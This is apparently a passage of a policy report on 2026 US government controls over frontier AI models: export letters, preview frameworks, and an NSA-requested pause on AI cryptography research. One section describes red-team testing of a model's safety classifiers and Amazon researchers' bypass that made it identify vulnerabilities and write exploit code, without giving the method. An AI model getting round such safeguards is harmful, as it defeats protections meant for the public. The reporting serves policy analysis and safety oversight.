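In June 2026 the US government asked the leading AI laboratories for early access to their models. Like METR, it relied on the companies' consent. Ten days after the request, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a preview system for models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

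The agencies had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to test these capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know whether its next model will qualify.

They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

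The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the date when the company plans to give it to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the reduction a minor win for the industry, but added that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

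The order states that nothing "in this section" authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. That disclaimer covers only the section on previews, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department's action against Anthropic therefore did not violate the order's wording, though a company reading the order would hardly have expected it.

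The order contains no requirement to submit papers. A company could publish a new training method without showing it to anyone in government.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same model underneath. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. (The law firm HSF Kramer dates Mythos 5 to April, but the model Anthropic announced that month was the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.)

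Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

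Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter, which Bloomberg (2026) quoted a few days later, required a licence before the company could export either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It gave no specific details of the danger, and it threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.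 Anthropic's own statements mention no such deadline, only that the directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when Commerce withdrew the remaining controls. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and users got Fable 5 back on July 1.

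In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic had also tried to repeat Amazon's results on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, could produce the same exploit code.

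This account serves Anthropic's interests, and Commerce did not publish its own evidence at the time. But if the account is right, the controls did not hinder attackers, because they could have used another model. Defenders lost access to the models for up to 18 days, and the public gained a somewhat better filter that Anthropic could probably have built without a shutdown.

### A licence letter to one company

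Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Commerce usually controls exports through public rules and lists. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that broader public rules often follow. The letter to Anthropic covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States.

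An ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through that review and did not need to. He would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had assessed the risk itself and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing group inside Commerce. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Without the center's findings, outsiders cannot tell why the letter was still sent, though the center may have tested the safeguards only afterward or judged them strong but inadequate.

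The letter was based on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

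Lawyers doubted that either provision covered remote use of Fable 5. Someone who uses the model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

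Commerce could respond that selling access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can use "distillation", which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing, because Commerce's rules on deemed exports do not cover a finished program, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

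The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. The theory could justify restrictions on a model that outputs weapon designs, but Lutnick's letter covered whole models and identified no such answers. The government's case is strongest for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since access to the weights probably does release the technology.

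The second provision seems an even worse basis for cutting off a law office in Toronto, because it concerns Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process the statute sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. A company could hardly comply with a rule, or argue that it had complied, without answers to questions like these.

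### Foreign staff, customers and Legion's lawsuit

For two weeks, Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreign employee use Mythos 5, even in its San Francisco offices. The June 26 letter did not loosen the rules on Fable 5, so the restriction on that model lasted until the end of the month. Anthropic was repairing Fable 5's safeguards during this period, and any foreign safety researcher needed a licence to test the repairs.

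Customers abroad lost tools that some of them used to defend their networks. HSF Kramer advised companies outside the United States to plan for losing American models without warning. It also noted that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it might collect data on users' citizenship, presumably so it could selectively exclude foreigners next time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warned that decisions about who may use these models were quietly moving out of open politics.

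One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the directive, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statutes. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from control.

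Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, while the case was still pending. Legion got the access it wanted, which left a judge little to decide, and it appears that no court ruled on whether the letter was legal. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing. As in the *Progressive* case, the government dropped its restriction before a higher court could settle the law, so Commerce remains free to send another such letter.

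### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, began with a small group of customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that officials had cleared the model for a broad launch, so the delay was about 12 days.

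No statute or licence letter required OpenAI to wait, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler gave that argument some support in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process. A company might challenge such a threat under *Bantam Books*, but that case concerned books, and a court might well give the government more room to restrict a working model than a text.

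In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had also begun choosing who could use new models early, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve AI releases. The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* that companies wanted to be on the list of trusted partners but struggled to learn how the program worked.

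The administration finished the framework in August and kept it secret. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress attacked the whole approach as "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

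In December, VandeHei reported in Axios that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The June order gives officials no power to reject models. Either the companies gave in to pressure, or officials used other powers such as export control. In both cases, the companies faced something very close to the preclearance the order had disclaimed.

### Models, papers and safety evaluations

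All of these measures were aimed at models, but some of them affected research papers indirectly.

| Measure | Effect on models | Effect on papers and evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, June 2 | Voluntary government preview of up to 30 days | No duty to submit papers |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Licence required for any foreign person | Researchers could not run new experiments on the two models |
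| Request to OpenAI, June | Approved customers only for about 12 days | Most outside researchers had to wait to test the model |
| Anthropic's commitments, June 30 | Earlier access for government testers | Government sees reports on misuse before publication |
| Request about British testers, September | US review comes first | British safety tests may start later |

An academic studying how often Fable 5 refused dangerous requests could still have published the results she already had on June 12. But she could not have run another test until July, even if a journal's referee had asked for one. The letter could therefore have delayed her paper by almost three weeks, although it gave officials no power over the paper itself.

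Officials do not seem to have directly controlled system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. There is no public report that officials edited or blocked one. But a company normally publishes the card when it releases the model, so holding back a release can also keep the model's safety results from the public.

On June 30, Anthropic promised to give government partners its threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models, before publishing them. This was the closest thing to prepublication review, but Anthropic did not promise to wait for approval or accept changes. It was advance notice, much like the copies of its cryptography results that the company sent to the government in July. Officials who see a draft can still ask for cuts, and a company that depends on their goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

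The clearest effect on safety evaluations came in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes the request as a way to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) gives a shorter explanation, "Because they're American companies".

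The request changed the order of testing but did not ask the companies to exclude the British permanently. Still, testers who receive a model later have less time to find problems before its release. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so the request delayed people already doing useful safety work.

### What a government preview can and cannot catch

The best argument for these previews is that they give officials time to prepare for a dangerous ability. According to an Associated Press report that HSF Kramer cites, a Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. If the government and the operators of banks and power grids can use such a model before criminals can, they have a chance to repair such flaws. The June order also created a clearinghouse, which opened in July, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

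Even Anthropic and the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accept that the government may restrict a model, and objected mainly to the procedure. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Center would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

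The process was also quick. Officials resolved the two best-known cases in 12 and 18 days, while the Pentagon allows about four weeks to review a technical paper. But a cabinet secretary handled one of those cases himself, and he could not do that for dozens of models a year. A deadline in the rules would be a more reliable way to keep reviews quick than his personal involvement.

Fable 5 is a mixed example for supporters of early access. The US government had tested the safeguards before the launch, but the bypass that alarmed it came from Amazon within three days of release. A preview will miss some problems that a much larger group of users soon finds. That supports giving the government some power to act after release, though not necessarily the power to cut off all foreigners at once.

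Secrecy about the criteria does more damage. Anthropic warned that if officials recalled models over every narrow jailbreak, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Without a published standard, other companies could not know whether officials now intended to do so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" of licensing and suggested that the administration may have acted on a grudge. The administration had been fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude and had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are some evidence against a grudge, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

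A company also has no clear place to appeal if officials turn it down. The June order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer could challenge a licence letter, as Legion did, but a model can lose much of its commercial value before a judge rules. The Pentagon's review system at least gives authors a written procedure for appealing to a senior official.

Previews also depend on a planned release. The government's 30-day preview period ends on the date when a company plans to share its model with partners, and a company that keeps the model for its own researchers has no such date. It may ask the NSA whether an unfinished model qualifies, but it doesn't have to. Export controls cover slightly more, because the deemed-export rules can apply to a company's own foreign staff. But a team of US citizens and green card holders could use an unreleased model for months without a licence.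 If the team used the model to discover something dangerous, neither the June order nor a letter like Lutnick's would require them to show officials a paper about it before publishing.

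## The pause on AI cryptography research in 2026

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They were testing unreleased models, so the government's preview system did not require them to report anything. Both companies told the government anyway. According to news reports based on unnamed sources, the NSA asked the leading laboratories to pause this kind of research. In early December officials warned the public but did not name the algorithms at risk.

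### From private talks to a public warning

Most of what is known about events before December comes from unnamed sources in news reports. The companies and agencies confirmed much of the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Laboratories tell officials how fast their models are improving at code-breaking mathematics | Unnamed sources |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
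| November | Google's research almost stops | Two unnamed sources |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes separate research on lattices | Public papers |
| December 2 | Three federal offices warn of new discoveries, and the NSA issues guidance | Public statements |
| December 3 | NIST promises a faster timetable for retiring older standards | Public statement |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Public statement |
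| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA has proposed rules for the research | Two unnamed sources |

VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it.

Reuters gave the fullest account of the pause, in an article that Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' sources said all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request, but VandeHei, writing the same day, thought it unclear whether all of them had. Reuters gave no starting date for OpenAI's pause. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), The Information had reported that pause a week earlier, and the New York Times had then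 traced it to the NSA.

Anthropic released its lattice papers even though its cryptography work had reportedly been on hold for weeks. It may have finished the papers before October, or the pause may have covered only attacks on cryptography already in use.

On December 2 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use. The three offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to do the same (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to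 2027*). VandeHei reported that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the laboratories expected, and that they welcomed it.

### What the companies disclosed and withheld

The two laboratories confirmed their part in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. NIST's post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses, and the public faces no immediate threat. The laboratories named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

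The companies also said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Officials therefore had some influence over the announcement, as a reviewer would, but the companies did not say whether officials could have blocked it.

Replacing a broken cipher everywhere takes years, which is a good reason to keep the methods secret for longer than coordinated disclosure usually allows. A software company can fix a bug by sending out a corrected version within weeks, but nobody can correct the mathematics behind a cipher. Every website, phone and payment terminal that relies on it has to switch to a different one.

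That reason is weaker for the names of the algorithms. A name would tell attackers where to look, but it would also tell defenders what to replace first, and experts began guessing within days. Soghoian (2026) collected several of their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected library of cryptographic code, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that someone may have found a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which do much the same jobs as RSA with shorter keys. Flerov had similarly taken the silence of the physics journals as a clue in 1942. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

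Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in their own sense. They may call a cipher broken if any attack beats the security it is supposed to provide, even if the attack is impractical. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack a million times faster would still need about 2^108 steps, far more than any existing computer could manage, yet experts would want to replace the curve. Schneier's source could therefore be right without contradicting the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat.

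### Why two separate discoveries matter

The companies said that their researchers "separately found weaknesses", which could mean that they found the same weakness, two related ones or two unrelated ones.

If the two laboratories found the same flaw, the case resembles the neutron experiments of 1939, when groups in Paris and New York reached the same result within weeks of each other. A third laboratory with a good enough model could probably find the flaw too. If they found different flaws, the older algorithms evidently have more than one that current AI can find, so someone else could discover a third even if officials kept both findings secret.

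However, two American companies are a narrow sample. Both have enormous computing power and some of the world's most capable models, and a group without these might need far longer. Secrecy may still be worthwhile if it gives banks and hospitals another year or two.

The time between the two discoveries would be the best available evidence of how long the secret might last, though a single pair would give outsiders only a rough estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI could work out the gap, but they are withholding their exact dates. They could publish just the length of the gap, say three weeks or five months, without describing either method.

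The public warning probably also shortened the time the secret could be kept. Rival laboratories now know that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that the post-quantum standards do not share those weaknesses. Both facts would help them decide where to spend a large computing budget. Officials could hardly have avoided this, since they could not ask the world to replace its encryption without giving a reason.

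### The NSA's three proposals

Two sources told Reuters that the NSA has shared proposed rules with AI companies. One proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Employers often require clearances for secret government work, but Reuters noted that this requirement has rarely restricted theoretical science.

Such a requirement would have no obvious legal basis, since officials normally cannot classify what a company discovers on its own. The NSA could write it into contracts or persuade companies to adopt it as their own policy. Researchers who accepted clearances would probably also come under lifelong prepublication review.

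The NSA is also considering a requirement that it be the first to see any significant findings in AI code-breaking. This comes closest to prepublication review, but the reports do not specify whether the agency also wants the much stronger right to stop publication. They also do not define "significant" or give a time limit. Under the voluntary 1981 scheme, authors could ignore the agency's objections.

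The remaining proposal would limit how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI have already started to do something similar, saying in their joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography". Under that wording, a graduate student might still be able to test a newly proposed algorithm, as Anthropic's researchers did with HAWK. But cryptographers test established algorithms by attacking them too, and safeguards can't easily distinguish users who plan to report a weakness from those who plan to use it. The safeguards also wouldn't affect anyone running a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

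Reuters could not determine whether the government intends the rules as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions. It is therefore unclear whether the rules would apply to universities and small companies, or only to the three laboratories that have reportedly paused.

The Commerce Department has traditionally regulated the spread of American cryptography, and its letter to Anthropic in June showed how quickly it can act. The pause might make that job easier, because a company that withholds results at the government's request may lose the fundamental research exemption for them. If Commerce also listed the technology as controlled, the company would need a licence to share it with many of its own foreign employees.

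### Should the government decide?

In a podcast broadcast on December 6 and quoted by Reuters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when". He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and described encryption as something of a special case because of the government's strong interest in it.

The NSA both makes and breaks codes, so a weakness that few people know about is both a danger and an opportunity for it. Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, seeing research before publication would alert it when a company was about to reveal one of the NSA's methods. When the government learns of a security flaw, it already has a process for weighing secrecy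 against public safety, but Soghoian thinks that process is tilted toward secrecy.

The December warning is some evidence against the worst version of this suspicion. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years with the NSA's encouragement, but this time the agency publicly urged a move away from older algorithms within months of its first talks with the laboratories. It may have done so partly because it could not rely on several private companies to keep the secret.

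Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to attack encryption, according to VandeHei. The companies protect that work without government supervision. The risk of theft is the best argument for pausing the research, not just holding back papers, because a spy cannot steal a result that nobody has produced. However, a spy could still steal the model and use it to do the same research in China. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models, which addresses that risk more directly than a pause does.

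Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing research but accepts that defenders may need time before researchers reveal a weakness (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also welcomes coordination between laboratories and security agencies. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she thinks nobody can assume that mathematical ideas will stay inside one country or a few companies. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest. She wrote two days before Reuters reported the proposals, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement the next day.

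That citation is awkward for Altman because his company publicly endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, and a day later he defended the government's right to decide. The positions are compatible if he thinks officials have the right to decide but are deciding badly, though he did not say so in the remarks Reuters quoted.

Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would continue the research that Americans could not do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. His argument is more persuasive about the long run than about the next year. The United States could not keep public-key cryptography to itself, but a pause would succeed if it delayed foreign rivals until most banks had changed their systems. It may not delay them, however, because the NSA has no authority over laboratories in China.

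Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He points to two earlier failures. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration later dropped the plan. The second failure was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers used to make keys. NIST withdrew it after documents leaked in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence over the standard.

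In both of Castro's examples the government wanted access to other people's messages, but no one has reported such a motive for the 2026 pause. Clipper is still relevant because an outsider, Blaze, found a flaw in a system the government was promoting as safe. Blaze (2026) defended Anthropic's work on November 30, the day it published its lattice papers, although he was no admirer of the AI industry. "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers," he wrote on social media. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies have also objected to the proposals.

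### What the pause may have cost

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days is an estimate of the general gap between models, while the pause covered a single subject, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic lost two-thirds of its lead. Anthropic would have lost ground in cryptography only if a Chinese laboratory spent those weeks on the same problems, and there is no public evidence of whether one did.

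The 90-day figure is more useful for estimating how long secrecy might last. If the estimate is right and an American laboratory found a weakness in September with its best model, a Chinese laboratory would have a comparable model by December. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details and are hurrying, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Most organizations will take longer. This is a rough guide, since the estimate may compare released models and the discoveries came from unreleased ones.

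The other source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it. US AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and under a clearance rule the companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff. Both sources said that researchers were frustrated.

The pause could also delay the discovery of weaknesses in the replacement algorithms. Governments and companies are rushing to adopt two NIST standards built on lattices. ML-KEM lets computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Anthropic's papers of November 30 described a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, which both standards use. The attack requires far too much computation to matter today, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, according to Otto (2026),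 in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. If a better attack exists, the best time to find it is before the world has finished installing the standards. A pause that covered research on them would therefore increase the risk of having to replace algorithms twice. None of the reports specifies whether the pause covers that research.

### Did defenders learn what they needed?

For many organizations, the most useful advice did not depend on knowing the method, and a competent network engineer could start following it the same day. The NSA told operators to list every place where they use public-key cryptography, update the systems that manage their keys and certificates, identify equipment they cannot upgrade, and adopt the latest version of the protocol that secures web traffic. It named NIST's post-quantum standards as the replacement and suggested larger versions of older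 algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The warning helps a hospital or an embassy decide which messages to protect first, because those that must stay private for 20 years need stronger encryption now, while those that won't matter next month do not.

The warnings were much less clear about urgency. The agencies said that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but that the discoveries posed a "significant threat" when combined with quantum computing. The Korea Herald put that phrase in its headline, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a "measured approach" for most users, but NIST, in a short statement on December 3, told organizations to speed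 up aggressively. NIST did not say whether RSA or P-256 was affected, or whether the problem involved quantum computers at all, as Soghoian pointed out. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

The vagueness also led people to connect the warning with the wrong research. Otto's article linked it to Anthropic's lattice papers, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies were referring to them. This confusion could have been harmful, because the lattice papers concern the standards that the NSA wanted everyone to adopt, and a reader who thought those standards were the problem might have delayed adopting them. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI clarified that the weaknesses were unrelated.

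Some defenders learned more than others. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. That is safe advice for a company with money and engineers to spare, but less helpful to a small utility that uses both and can afford to replace only one next year. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak.

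He worries that organizations will rush the change and bring down important systems. Programmers at least had years to plan and test when they corrected dates in old software for the year 2000. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST to speak publicly for the government because so many specialists distrust the NSA.

Anthropic's handling of the lattice papers shows how this could work. It first shared them privately with the government and several cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. When Anthropic published the papers, the group released its own assessment, which found no practical break of any standard in use. According to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), rumors still spread before publication, partly because people noticed the group's new website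 and took it as a sign of disaster. The rumors lost much of their force once specialists could read the papers.

Publishing the lattice work was safe because the attack was impractical, but the secret findings concern cryptography that people are using. An independent group could still assess those findings in private and report only which algorithms are weaker, roughly how much an attack would cost, and whether larger keys would help. The utility could then decide what to replace first, and an attacker would still have to find the method.

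## What the eight cases show about delay, needless secrecy and leaks

The table below compares the eight cases. "Defenders" are the people who needed a finding to protect something, such as a cipher's users or laboratories watching for a pandemic.

| Case | Who reviewed, and by what power | Typical delay | What they needlessly withheld | How secrets got out | What happened to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
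| Pentagon and CIA manuscripts | Agency offices, under signed agreements | Target of 20 working days for papers; 3 to 14 months for five known books | About four-fifths of the cuts to one historian's book | Authors who skipped review; leaks that nobody solved | No known case involved a repair |
| University research | Commerce, State and the Pentagon, under export law and grants | 38 days for an average licence in 2023 | Perhaps many of the 100-plus papers withdrawn in 1982 | Mainly spying and trade, a 1982 panel found | Foreign safety testers may need licences |
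| Nuclear physics, 1940–46 | A committee of physicists, by consent | Until the war ended; five years for plutonium | Plutonium papers, for months after officials had described the element | Spies; a Soviet reader noticed the silence | British allies missed a useful result on graphite |
| Cryptography, 1975–2000 | The NSA, through patent orders, export rules and a voluntary scheme | From weeks to decades | A cipher device already described in print | Others rediscovered it; an activist posted a paper | Users of weak ciphers got no warning |
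| Bird flu, 2011–12 | An advisory board, backed by federal funding | 4 to 6 months | Disputed, since the board reversed itself | A conference talk; two groups had similar results | Nobody built a way to send them the details privately |
| AI laboratories' own work | Managers, as employers | 6 to 9 months in the best-known cases | Reportedly, findings that embarrassed the company | Outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 | HAWK's designers heard weeks early |
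| AI models in 2026 | Commerce and the White House, by licence letter and request | 12 to 18 days | Possibly two whole models, if Anthropic's account is right | Weaker models already had the disputed ability | Customers lost defensive tools |
| AI cryptography in 2026 | The NSA, by request | At least two months so far | Possibly the names of the weak algorithms | Unnamed sources revealed the pause | They got a public warning without names |

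The most dangerous findings did not always face the longest delays. The bird flu board settled its dispute within six months, while one of William Friedman's cipher patents from the 1930s was held up for 67 years. Delay seems to have depended more on whether anyone had a reason to finish the review. Nobody was pressing the NSA about Friedman's patent, but Anthropic was losing customers every day that Commerce restricted its models, and members of Congress were asking questions.

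The comparison is biased against secrecy, however. Most of these cases became public through a leak, a lawsuit or declassification, so they are far from a random sample. Weart observed that any attempt at secrecy "must by its very nature follow a course that is difficult to observe." The table would not include a case in which reviewers stopped a paper that would have led to thousands of deaths and nobody ever found the result again.

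*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) partly gets around this problem by studying more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War. The office lifted them all at once when the war ended, so Gross could examine secrets that had held as well as those that had failed. He concluded that the orders apparently kept sensitive technology out of public view. They also slowed later inventions that would have built on the secret ones, and the affected companies moved their patenting into other fields until at least 1960. This is the best evidence that compulsory secrecy can work, and it suggests that the harm can outlast the secrecy by at least fifteen years.

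### Why reviewers prefer to wait

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is one chance in a hundred that a paper would help an attacker. If releasing it could end her career and holding it for six months has no consequences for her, she will hold it. She will needlessly delay about 99 of every hundred such papers.

*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023), her testimony to a Senate committee, traces complaints about this imbalance to 1956, when a Pentagon committee found that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for letting sensitive information out but rarely for over-protecting it. Nearly fifty years later, the 9/11 Commission reached the same conclusion: "No one has to pay the long-term costs of over-classifying information." A former intelligence officer admitted in The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification* that he had punished people for mishandling documents, even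 by accident, but never for overclassifying them.

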